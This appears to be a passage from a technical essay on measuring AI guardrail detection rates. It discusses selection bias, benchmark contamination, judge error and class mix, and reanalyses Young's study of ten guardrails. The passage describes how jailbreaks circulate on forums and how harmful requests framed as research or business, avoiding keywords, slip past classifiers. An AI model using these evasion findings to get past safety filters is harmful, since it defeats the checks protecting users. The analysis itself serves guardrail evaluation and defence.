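Experiments with other language tasks suggest that shared errors can matter a great deal. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made four test sets harder by removing the examples that were easy for one model. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations and discards any example that enough of them classify correctly. They repeated the process with 18 models.

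Stronger filtering models generally produced harder sets. On MNLI, where the task is to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filtering model did especially badly, as expected from the example of shared errors.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this may be noise, since nearly all the scores on the hardest versions of MNLI fell between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few examples can change a model's rank. Annotators also disagreed on an unusually large share of the examples left after filtering, so the comparisons depended heavily on contested labels.

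Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI and AdversarialQA, two datasets of examples that people wrote to fool a particular model, but they consider this evidence too limited for strong conclusions. They did not test any guardrails. Still, if a vendor builds a test set from its own guardrail's past failures, the set will probably understate that guardrail's detection rate and favour competitors with different weaknesses.

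### When selection bias is recoverable

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, show when researchers can recover a fact about a population from a selected sample. One of their examples is a study of job training in which people with higher incomes are more likely to report their earnings. Collecting more reports in the same way would not remove the bias.

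For a guardrail, the population is all the attacks from which the builders selected. Let B = 1 for an attack that entered the benchmark, and let Z be its kind. All the probabilities below are among harmful prompts. The main theorem implies that the detection rates by kind are recoverable from the benchmark alone if and only if Z separates B from the verdict in the causal diagram. In that case, for every kind z,

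P(f(X) = 1 | Z = z) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = z, B = 1).

To calculate the overall detection rate, the evaluator also needs each kind's share of all the attacks. These shares have to come from another source, because selection distorts them in the benchmark. A second theorem shows that with those shares, the usual reweighting by kind gives the correct overall rate.

In the two-guardrail example, the old guardrail's verdict determines B, and both guardrails' verdicts depend on the text. Kind separates B from the new verdict if it is the only feature of the text that affects both guardrails' errors. If both also make more errors on unusual vocabulary, for instance, a path from B to the new verdict stays open, and the evaluator would have to record vocabulary too.

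Selection on the tested guardrail's own verdicts is harder to undo. Suppose the builders include 20% of the attacks that it catches and 80% of those that it misses. If its true detection rate is 50%, the benchmark shows

(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 20%.

A guardrail with a true rate of 20% would get the same score if the benchmark's builders ignored its verdicts. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models like this to prove that the true rate cannot be recovered from the benchmark, however large it is.

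If the builders kept the rejected candidates, the evaluator can run the guardrail on them to find the inclusion rates of 20% and 80%, and then reverse the calculation. However, published benchmarks often contain only the accepted prompts. The rejected candidates are a form of missing data, and *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) describes this connection between selection and missingness.

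Even without those records, the odds ratio, which is the odds of detection for one kind of attack divided by the odds for another, is still correct if inclusion depends only on the verdict. Inclusion then multiplies the odds for every kind of attack by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Medical case-control studies, which choose participants by whether they have the disease, can recover the odds ratio for the same reason.

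A claim about next year's attacks requires both recovering the detection rate in the builders' original pool and transporting it from that pool to the target.

### Judges and filters

An attack often enters a collection only if an automated judge labels it successful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the success criterion it is supposed to apply. When the judge misapplies that criterion, the collection can include failed attacks or omit successful ones.

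Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and responses that three experts had labelled. They chose the language model Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. It wrongly counted 11.6% of the harmless responses as successful attacks and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones.

Even these error rates can let many failed attacks into a collection if few attempts succeed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed. At the same error rates, the judge would accept 189 of them and about 93 of the 800 failures, so a third of the accepted attacks would not have worked. If the claim is about attacks that work, these failures could bias the detection rate up or down, depending on whether they are easier or harder for the guardrail to catch than working attacks.

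The direction of the error in the score is easier to predict when the judge resembles the guardrail under test. Llama Guard, which is itself a guardrail, missed 60.9% of the harmful responses in the same comparison. If it selected the attacks, it would exclude many whose harm it does not recognise. Another guardrail that misses the same kinds of harm would then probably score too high.

Human filters can also remove difficult cases. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) went through their list of harmful requests several times, removing or rewriting any that people might plausibly make for benign reasons. They give the example of writing encryption functions, which developers need for security software and criminals need for ransomware. They reason, sensibly, that developers are unlikely to want a model that refuses such requests.

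A product's attackers may send ambiguous requests, which are probably harder to classify. Suppose a guardrail detects 90% of clear attacks and 50% of ambiguous ones, and 30% of attacks on the product are ambiguous. A benchmark with only clear attacks gives a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate for the product is 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% = 78%. If the evaluator records ambiguity as a covariate, overlap fails because the benchmark has no ambiguous attacks. If not, the ambiguous attacks are mixed into the other strata and exchangeability fails.

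### Circulation on forums

Prompts that people share online might seem closer to a random sample of real attacks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from 14 online sources and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The collection covers December 2022 to December 2023. To enter it, an attack had to pass through several filters:

- Its author had to share it on one of the platforms that the researchers chose for their popularity.
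- On most platforms, a user's tag, a keyword or the name of the forum had to mark it as a jailbreak.
- On Reddit and Discord, it generally had to follow a standard format for sharing prompts, so that the researchers could extract it.

If an attacker keeps a successful method private, it never enters a collection of shared jailbreaks, so overlap fails for private attacks. Two researchers who used the same collection method six months apart could also have gathered different mixes of prompts, because the sources change over time. JailbreakChat, one of the source websites, stopped updating after May 2023. Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks shared each month came from Discord and Reddit, but from September more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts.

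Publicity can also make an attack easier to stop. When Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of them had success rates below 10%. Chao and colleagues think that OpenAI probably blocked the popular forum template because it was widely known. Guardrail developers can read the same forums, so a newer guardrail is likely to detect a higher percentage of shared attacks than of private ones, even within the same family.

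Selecting prompts by user votes can have the opposite effect. JailbreakChat let users vote on how well each prompt worked against ChatGPT. Its top-rated prompts are attacks that worked against one model at one time, and a guardrail with similar weaknesses may score lower on them than on novel attacks.

Forum prompts are not fully independent either. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine prompts each, about 250 in total, or up to 18% of the collection. If one account's prompts are variants of a single idea, a guardrail will tend to catch or miss them together, and the usual margin of error will be too small.

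### Authors' ideas of harm

Many benchmarks begin with a list of harms their creators consider important. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, and several team members then wrote requests that would violate laws or widely held norms. HarmBench contains 510 requests, 110 of which include an image. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories chosen with reference to OpenAI's policies.

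Including equal numbers of prompts per category makes results easier to compare but doesn't reflect real use. Yu and colleagues cite figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which sexual content was about 120 times as common as self-harm (5.93% of queries versus 0.05%). Reweighting can correct for this if the benchmark records each prompt's category and the guardrail performs consistently within each category.

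Reweighting the prompts cannot account for a harm that the benchmark leaves out. The resulting detection rate is likely to be too high, because guardrail developers probably consult the same company policies as benchmark developers and train on the same well-known harms. A harm missing from the benchmark is therefore more likely to be missing from the training data too. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed explicitly described their own blind spots, so users often get no warning of such gaps.

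Authors also choose how to express each harm, and this choice can make a benchmark harder. Mazeika and colleagues wanted some requests that a search engine could not easily answer, so they wrote 100 that depend on an accompanying passage of text. One of the researchers searched for answers to 20 of these, spending ten minutes on each, and found none. The same kind of search found answers for half of a sample from AdvBench. Attacks on language models succeeded considerably more often with the requests that depend on a passage. If these requests are also harder for guardrails to detect, a benchmark with an unusually large share of them will understate the detection rate.

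In JailbreakBench, attacks written by another language model succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the 18 requests borrowed from AdvBench but on only 58% of the newly written ones. Chao and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the mix of categories. An evaluator could test this explanation by comparing the sources within each category, but with so few requests the result would be imprecise.

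### Separate sources for harmful and benign prompts

Attack collections contain few benign prompts, so benchmark builders often get those elsewhere. If they use ordinary questions about recipes and travel, almost any guardrail will let the prompts through, so the false alarm rate will be low. If they write benign prompts that resemble attacks, the guardrail will raise more false alarms than it would in normal use.

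JailbreakBench takes the second approach. It pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic, such as a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests, and Vicuna refused 9%. Such prompts help find models that react to alarming words, but a 60% refusal rate on them does not mean that a bank's customers would be refused that often.

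Differences in style between the sources can also raise a guardrail's accuracy on the benchmark. In Shen and colleagues' collection, jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1.5 times the length of regular prompts. A guardrail that reacted only to length would separate the two groups better than chance, but it would do no better than chance on the target if attacks and ordinary questions there were equally long. Classifiers can often recognise a prompt's dataset from subtler cues too.

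The choice of benign prompts can also affect the detection rate, by changing where the threshold is set. Suppose an evaluator lowers the threshold until the guardrail flags 5% of a set of very easy benign prompts. This will give a high detection rate, but the guardrail will flag more than 5% of real users' harder benign questions. Raising the threshold to reduce these false alarms will then lower the detection rate below the published figure.

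### Why more benchmarks may not help

The biases of many benchmarks might cancel out. Economists face the same question when they test a social programme at several sites. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied letters from the company Opower that compared households' energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to use less. Electric utilities across the United States had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

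The first ten trials covered about 508,000 households and found an average energy saving of 1.707%. The average across the next 101 was 1.26%. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten to predict the later results, adjusting for features such as electric heating, house size and energy use relative to neighbours. One method assumed that savings changed in a straight line with these features, and the other reweighted the households:

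| Method | Predicted average saving minus actual saving |
|---|---|
| Straight-line adjustment | 0.66 percentage points |
| Reweighting | 0.41 percentage points |

The original gap was about 0.45 points, so reweighting hardly helped and the straight-line adjustment made the prediction worse. Predicted savings also did not correlate with actual savings at individual later sites. The errors would have overstated a national programme's first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

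The early sites differed in ways that affected the result. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also tended to start with heavy energy users, who had more to save, before expanding to other customers. Allcott does not regard these choices as mistakes, because starting where a programme works best can be a good use of money.

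With a single test site, the evaluator has to assume that people with the same covariates would see the same effect at that site as in the target population. With many sites, the effects can differ as long as the differences average out, as they would if the sites were chosen at random. Likewise, ten benchmarks provide stronger evidence than one if their builders' choices push scores in different directions. But if all ten draw on the same forums and policies, their average score will have much the same bias as each individual score, and its margin of error will be misleadingly small.

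Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials found the surgery fairly effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark prompts, or close copies, in the guardrail's training data. It makes the guardrail depend on the test prompts, so the score is biased even for the source, meaning other prompts that the same selection process would produce. Selection differs from contamination because a selected benchmark can still give a correct error rate for the source.

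Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common in the source, and a guardrail detects 90% of one kind and 50% of the other when the prompts are new to it. Half of the benchmark's prompts of each kind were in its training data, and it catches all of those:

| | First kind | Second kind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the source | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Contaminated benchmark | 95% | 75% | 85% |

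Reweighting by kind cannot correct the score, because the detection rate for each kind is too high. If the target contained only the second kind, reweighting would give 75%, but the true rate would be 50%.

An evaluator could detect contamination by testing the guardrail on fresh prompts from the same source. The best option is a random part of the original collection that the builders never published. Otherwise, the builders could repeat the original procedure with the same sources, rules and judge. If the guardrail caught 85% of 400 published attacks and 70% of 400 fresh ones, the difference would be 15 points, with a margin of error of about six points. Any change in the procedure would add a selection effect, and the evaluator could no longer attribute the whole difference to contamination.

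Contamination can spread because benchmarks reuse requests from other benchmarks. Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 18 came from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a related competition. A guardrail trained on all three older sources would have had up to 45 of them in its training data, even if its developers had never opened JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues also offer their published attack prompts as training data for making models more robust. Training on those prompts may well improve safety, but they are then no longer a fair test of the trained model.

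HarmBench sets aside 410 of its requests for testing and forbids developers from tuning on them or on requests with the same meaning. This rule works only if developers follow it, and a developer who trains on web text may break it by accident. Yu and colleagues recommend checking for contamination, tracking when test data became public and designing test sets that are hard to leak.

A guardrail's settings can also depend on the test prompts, even if the guardrail was never trained on them. In a mild example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each benchmark in its headline average. It would be fairer to choose the mode on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

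*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) distinguishes contamination from a process in which developers gradually come to define an ability by what the benchmark measures. A guardrail built around a benchmark's definition of harm could do just as well on new prompts from the same source, so good performance on those prompts does not rule out specialisation. The guardrail's score could be correct for that source and still be a poor guide to its performance on other attacks.

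Mazeika and colleagues showed how specialisation can arise when they trained a language model to resist one automated attack. That attack then succeeded only 5.9% of the time. The training also improved resistance to other attacks, but less against some that worked differently. Evaluators who tested the model only on new examples of the first attack would have seen the strong result and missed the weaker ones.

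Newly collected prompts avoid contamination, but someone still has to select them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests guardrails on six new threats, using prompts from a product's traffic that were new to all the guardrails. Those sets cover only threats that someone had noticed, and the product's defenders added benign cases where the traffic contained too few. Hand-written sets, including Young's 145 new prompts, depend on which attacks the writer thought of. A lower score on new prompts may therefore come from contamination of the old set, different selection in the new one, or both.

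## How much of a measured drop comes from the attacks being new?

A guardrail may score lower on new prompts because it can't recognise new attacks, or because the new prompts differ from the old ones in some other way. Both effects are present in Young's November 2025 study of ten guardrails, in which accuracy fell for nine. If benign prompts are left out, four of those drops are too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The other five guardrails still have detection rates 18 to 62 percentage points lower on the new attacks, and the study cannot show how much of that is due to novelty.

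### Ten guardrails, two sets of prompts

Young tested openly available guardrails from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI on 1,300 public prompts from existing datasets and 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Of the harmful public prompts, 100 were plain requests from JailbreakBench and 700 were jailbreaks from two public collections. Most of Young's prompts were harmful requests that the sender presents as research, corporate business or a customer's problem. Every prompt was a single message in English, and each guardrail judged it once.

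| Guardrail | Published drop (points) | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 64.8% | 24.1% |
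| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91.0% | 33.8% |

The tenth guardrail, a community-built version of LlamaGuard, is missing from Young's table. A bar chart in the paper shows a 31-point drop that matches none of the nine above, so it presumably belongs to that guardrail. The paper also contrasts 91% accuracy on public prompts with 24% on new ones, but no guardrail in the table has both figures.

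Young thinks the drops are consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks and may reflect contamination, but concedes that the results can't prove contamination because a difference in the kind of prompt could produce the same gap. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B over Qwen3Guard-8B.

### Taking out the class mix

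About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guardrail that passed every prompt would therefore score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new set, a drop of 31.6 points. One that flagged every prompt would rise from 61.5% to 93.1% and beat all ten real guardrails on the new set. The community-built LlamaGuard passes almost every prompt, so the larger share of harmful prompts would by itself account for about 30 points of its 31-point drop in the chart.

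Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, met the same problem when they compared their Polish guardrail with an existing one, Bielik Guard. In the test set, 97% of the prompts involve crime. A classifier that labelled every prompt only as crime had an F1 of 0.910 across all categories combined, compared with 0.929 for their guardrail and 0.903 for Bielik Guard.

Young does not report the detection rates on public and new attacks, but readers can calculate them from the published tables. The totals imply 800 harmful and 500 benign public prompts, and 135 harmful and 10 benign new ones. The rows of the paper's dataset table do not add up to these totals, but the totals reproduce every guardrail's overall accuracy to within a tenth of a point.

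One number is missing: how many of the 10 new benign prompts each guardrail judged correctly. Call it b, which can be anything from 0 to 10. The paper gives each guardrail's accuracy on all 510 benign prompts, so

public harmful correct = 1,300 × public accuracy − (510 × benign accuracy − b)

new harmful correct = 145 × new accuracy − b.

Qwen3Guard-8B judged 1,183 public prompts, 49 new prompts and 465 benign prompts correctly. It therefore caught 718 + b of the 800 public attacks and 49 − b of the 135 new ones. If b is 0, its detection rate falls from 89.8% to 36.3%. If b is 10, it falls from 91.0% to 28.9%. The same calculation for all nine guardrails gives these ranges:

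| Guardrail | Detection rate, public attacks | Detection rate, new attacks | Change in detection rate (points) | Part of the published drop due to class mix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49–51% | 46–53% | Between a rise of 4 and a drop of 5 | 5–6 of 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 58–59% | 47–55% | Drop of 3–12 | 1–2 of 9.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21–22% | 19–27% | Between a rise of 6 and a drop of 3 | 24–25 of 26.2 |
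| ShieldGemma-9B | 32–34% | 24–32% | Drop of 0–9 | 20–21 of 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 82–83% | 43–50% | Drop of 31–40 | 2–3 of 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48–49% | 22–30% | Drop of 18–27 | 14–15 of 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 48–49% | 19–26% | Drop of 22–31 | 13–14 of 40.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 83–84% | 37–45% | Drop of 38–47 | 2–3 of 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% | Drop of 53–62 | 0–1 of 57.2 |

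The last column multiplies the change in the harmful share by the gap between each guardrail's accuracy on benign and harmful public prompts. WildGuard-7B's published figures are slightly inconsistent, so its row could be off by about a point.

The class mix accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop and almost none of Qwen3Guard-8B's. Their published drops differ by 31 points, but their behaviour on attacks differs by much more. LlamaGuard-3-8B passes 97% of benign prompts and misses most attacks, so its accuracy falls sharply on a set with few benign prompts. It catches only 21% of public attacks, so its detection rate can't fall by more than 21 points on new ones, and a small drop in that rate may mean only that a guardrail was already poor.

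Most of these guardrails pass about 90% or more of benign prompts. If the new benign prompts resemble the public ones, b is about 9 for those guardrails and the true change is close to the less favourable end of each range. But Young designed some of the new prompts to sit on the border between harmful and benign, so b may be lower.

### Small numbers

The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty about b. With 135 new attacks, sampling error adds a margin of about 7 to 9 points to each change in the detection rate. The drops for five guardrails, from ShieldGemma-2B to Qwen3Guard-8B, are far too large to be due to chance. The drops for LlamaGuard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-9B exceed the margin only near the top of their ranges. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-8B, the data are compatible with no change.

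As with forum prompts, the real margins will be wider if many of the 135 prompts are variations on a few ideas. A larger sample would settle whether chance matters. About 900 new attacks would give a margin of three points for a detection rate near 30%. Several people should write them, because 900 prompts by one person would only measure how well the guardrail detects that person's style of attack.

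### Dividing up the rest of the drop

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a general method for dividing a drop in performance into parts. The method compares the source and target populations on a shared mix of cases, which gives most weight to the kinds of case that are common in both. A kind of case that makes up a share p of the source and q of the target has a weight in the shared mix proportional to pq / (p + q).

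Here is an invented example in which a guardrail's detection rate falls from 88% on a benchmark to 38% on a new set:

| Attack family | Share of benchmark | Share of new set | Share of shared mix | Detection rate, benchmark | Detection rate, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 80% | 20% | 54.5% | 95% | 90% |
| Role-play | 20% | 40% | 45.5% | 60% | 40% |
| Professional framing | 0% | 40% | 0% | Unknown | 10% |

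The shared mix gives 79% with the benchmark's detection rates, so 9 points of the drop come from a greater share of role-play, a family the guardrail already had trouble detecting. The shared mix gives 67% with the new set's detection rates, so another 12 points come from attacks in familiar families being harder to catch. The remaining 29 points come from moving to the new set's own mix, which includes a family that the benchmark lacks. Only this last part reflects a new kind of attack, and even it includes some effect from the growth of role-play. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the first and last parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

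Their method lets the evaluator choose what defines a kind of case. If the evaluator chooses the label, the method separates out the effect of a change in class mix, which the recalculation above does more simply. To go further with Young's data, an evaluator would have to sort the public and new attacks by one common scheme, such as harm category and framing, because the paper's own categories don't overlap between the two sets and would leave the shared mix empty.

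*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a drop in performance into the part due to changes in the mix of cases and the part due to changes in outcomes for similar cases. It then searches for subgroups with an especially large decline, ignoring any below a minimum size that an expert sets beforehand. Several of Young's new categories contain only ten prompts, so a search like this would have little data to use.

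### Contamination

If the guardrails were trained on the public prompts, their public scores would be too high, and some of the drop would not come from the attacks being new. This could easily have happened, because every developer had access to those prompts. Górski and colleagues found that their own training data contained 899 of the 900 prompts in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark. Their guardrail had an F1 of 0.997 on it. On four other public sets, after they removed every exact match with the training data, its F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67.

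The benchmarks behind those two results also differ in their prompts and labels, so the results don't measure the effect of contamination. *GuardNet* (2026) interprets a similar contrast as evidence of memorisation. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of 0 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. But JailbreakBench's prompts are plain requests, and a detector built to spot hidden instructions could let them all through by design, whatever it had memorised.

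To isolate contamination, an evaluator has to compare the same prompts with and without exposure. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, did this for language models using 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which was correct. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving one the answers to half of the tasks and the other the answers to the rest, so that each task served as its own control. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. Paraphrasing a benchmark would not remove this effect, since exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks.

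The size of this effect can't be applied to guardrails, because Singh's models saw each leaked record 32 times in training and could only guess at records they hadn't seen. A guardrail can often recognise a harmful request that it has never seen. A developer could still use the same design by splitting a set of attacks in half at random, training one copy of the guardrail on each half and testing both copies on all the attacks. For people who can't retrain the guardrail, the next best test is to use fresh prompts from the same public sources.

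That second test detects only some forms of contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes contamination by exact copies of test prompts, by prompts with the same meaning, and by prompts from the same distribution, such as another random part of the same benchmark. Fresh prompts from a forum would expose a guardrail that had memorised old ones, but not one that had specialised by training on thousands of other prompts from the same forum.

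Contamination can also start before guardrail training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested public base models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for other uses, on 20 benchmarks. Some of the models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers. Qwen3Guard is built on one of the public Qwen3 models, and its developers trained it on more than 1.19 million examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* breaks these examples down by language but not by source, so outsiders can't check them for overlap with benchmarks. But a base model whose training data included a jailbreak from a forum hasn't necessarily learned to label it as harmful, so this form of exposure may matter less for guardrails than for models that answer exam questions.

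Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard-8B's entire drop only if the model would have detected just 29% to 36% of public attacks without exposure to them. That seems unlikely for plain requests like JailbreakBench's, whose harm is explicit, but it is harder to rule out for the 700 public jailbreaks. Drops can also occur without contamination. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that malicious-prompt classifiers lost between 1% and 25% in accuracy on datasets held out of their training.

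### Harder framing

Young's description of the new prompts suggests another explanation. The prompts avoid openly harmful terms and place the request in a plausible professional setting, so the guardrail has to infer the harm from context. Qwen3Guard's training may have made this harder. Its developers generated many of the training prompts from lists of keywords for each harm category, and a guardrail that relied on such words would miss requests that avoid them. The developers tried to prevent one version of this problem by pairing harmful prompts with safe ones of similar structure.

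An evaluator can isolate the effect of framing by writing each harmful request twice, once plainly and once in a professional setting, and publishing neither version before the test. The difference between the two detection rates is the effect of framing. Comparing detection rates for the new plain requests and similar published ones estimates the effect of contamination. For example, if a guardrail caught 90% of published plain requests, 85% of new plain requests and 35% of new framed ones, framing would account for 50 points of the drop and publication for at most 5. Young's study has no new plain versions of the same requests, so it changes both factors at once.

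*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* introduces BELLS, a benchmark with a similar structure. It combines three levels of harm (benign, borderline and harmful) with direct and disguised requests, across 11 harm categories. Specialised guardrails recognised some known jailbreak patterns, but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions asked directly. The plain versions are therefore necessary, because an evaluator can't assume that they are easier to catch.

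Górski and colleagues could separate the effects of framing and contamination on their guardrail by using the Polish version of PolyGuardPrompts, which marks prompts that wrap a request in role-play or fiction. None of its 1,725 prompts exactly matched their training data, and the share of harmful prompts was similar in the plain and framed groups (45.1% and 42.1%).

| Guardrail | Detection rate, plain | Detection rate, framed | Drop in F1 (95% interval) |
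|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta | 58.6% | 55.1% | 0.019 (−0.039 to 0.077) |
| Bielik Guard | 43.8% | 33.1% | 0.087 (0.016 to 0.156) |

Framing lowered detection by about 11 points for Bielik Guard and about 4 for Baszta, although the difference between the two guardrails was uncertain. The researchers expected Baszta to hold up better because they had trained it on generated prompts in a similar commanding style. Both drops are much smaller than Qwen3Guard-8B's, but they come from machine-translated prompts that used role-play rather than professional framing, so they are weak evidence about how much of Young's result could be due to framing.

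### Labels and unreadable verdicts

A guardrail also loses points when it disagrees with the evaluator about what counts as harmful. Several of Young's examples from the new attack categories look like ordinary requests. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandparent has died. In another, someone asks a company how it detects gradual damage to its machinery. A retailer may well want to screen for invented excuses, but neither prompt clearly belongs in any of Qwen3Guard's nine harm categories, which include violence, illegal acts and attempts to override a model's instructions.

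Young's annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. A high value shows that the annotators applied the same standard to the prompts, but the public datasets or the guardrails' developers may have used a different one.

Górski and colleagues' results show how much a different labeling standard can raise the false alarm rate. At the same thresholds, their guardrail flagged 5.5% of safe texts in their validation data and 85.5% of the posts labeled acceptable in BAN-PL, a collection from a Polish social media site. The site's moderators had left those posts up, but many contained profanity and insults, which the guardrail was trained to flag.

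To isolate the effect of the labelling standard, annotators could relabel the public and new prompts together under a single written policy, without knowing which set each prompt came from. To eliminate Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, about 80 to 92 of the 135 new attacks would have to turn out to be benign, even if the guardrail had passed every one of those. A smaller number would still raise its detection rate on new attacks. If b is 9 and 27 of the attacks it passed were really benign, that rate would be 37% rather than 30%.

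Relabelling can't fully separate this explanation from harder framing. A security tester and a thief posing as one may ask the same question in identical words. The professional setting that makes the attack hard to detect also makes the harmful label more debatable. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* observes that labels differ more between benchmarks for prompts than for responses. Qwen3Guard's developers suspect that some benchmark builders allow borderline prompts because they assume the language model will answer them safely, while others want to block them at the start.

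Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for disputed prompts. Young's parser, which converts each guardrail's answer into a verdict, names only safe and unsafe, so "controversial" answers may have counted as errors. On public sets of plainly harmful requests, such as HarmBench, counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe changes Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 by about two points. On three sets with more disputed prompts, it changes F1 by 12 to 15 points. The new prompts are probably closer to the second group, so counting "controversial" answers as errors would exaggerate the drop. Rescoring the saved answers with "controversial" counted as unsafe would show how much of the drop this explains.

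Other guardrails sometimes gave no verdict at all. Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the user's request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. According to the paper, the Granite model allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts through, yet its detection rate on them was 49.9%. Most likely, the parser could not read a verdict in the remaining 37.6%. If so, a product that blocked everything without a clear "safe" verdict would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts. Granite's drop, the smallest published, could then be larger or smaller, depending on how the unreadable answers were divided between the public and new prompts.

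### Prompts chosen to succeed

Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles the author expected to work. This makes them useful for finding weaknesses, but the measured drop then applies to one person's selection of difficult attacks. The mix of categories also affects the result. The new set includes 47 requests framed as research and 28 framed as corporate business, and the guardrails missed the corporate ones more often. A set with more research requests and fewer corporate ones would have produced smaller drops, even if every prompt were equally new.

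Selection within a category is harder to detect. A writer who thinks of ten ways to phrase a request will tend to keep the ones that seem most likely to get past a guardrail, and a writer who tests drafts on one guardrail will exaggerate the drop for that guardrail most. To isolate this effect, an evaluator could fix the harm categories and framings in advance, ask several writers with no access to the guardrails to produce prompts for each, and keep every prompt that meets the written policy's definition of harm. If a guardrail caught a much larger share of these prompts than of Young's in the same categories, the difference would come from how the prompts were chosen, since both sets would be new.

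## What do tests on held-out datasets and real user traffic show?

Young's results depend on 145 new prompts by one author. Other researchers have tested guardrails on whole datasets not used in training, and on prompts that real people sent to chatbots. These larger tests show different amounts of change in how well a guardrail ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, how many benign prompts it flags, and how many attacks it catches.

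### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They split their data at random into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until every part has been the test set. The test prompts therefore come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie*, from February 2026, compares this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the classifier trains on every dataset but one and is tested on the one left out.

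Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to divert a model from its task, often placed in an email or web page the model reads for the user. The classifiers were probes, which read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

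The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold or depend on the proportion of harmful prompts.

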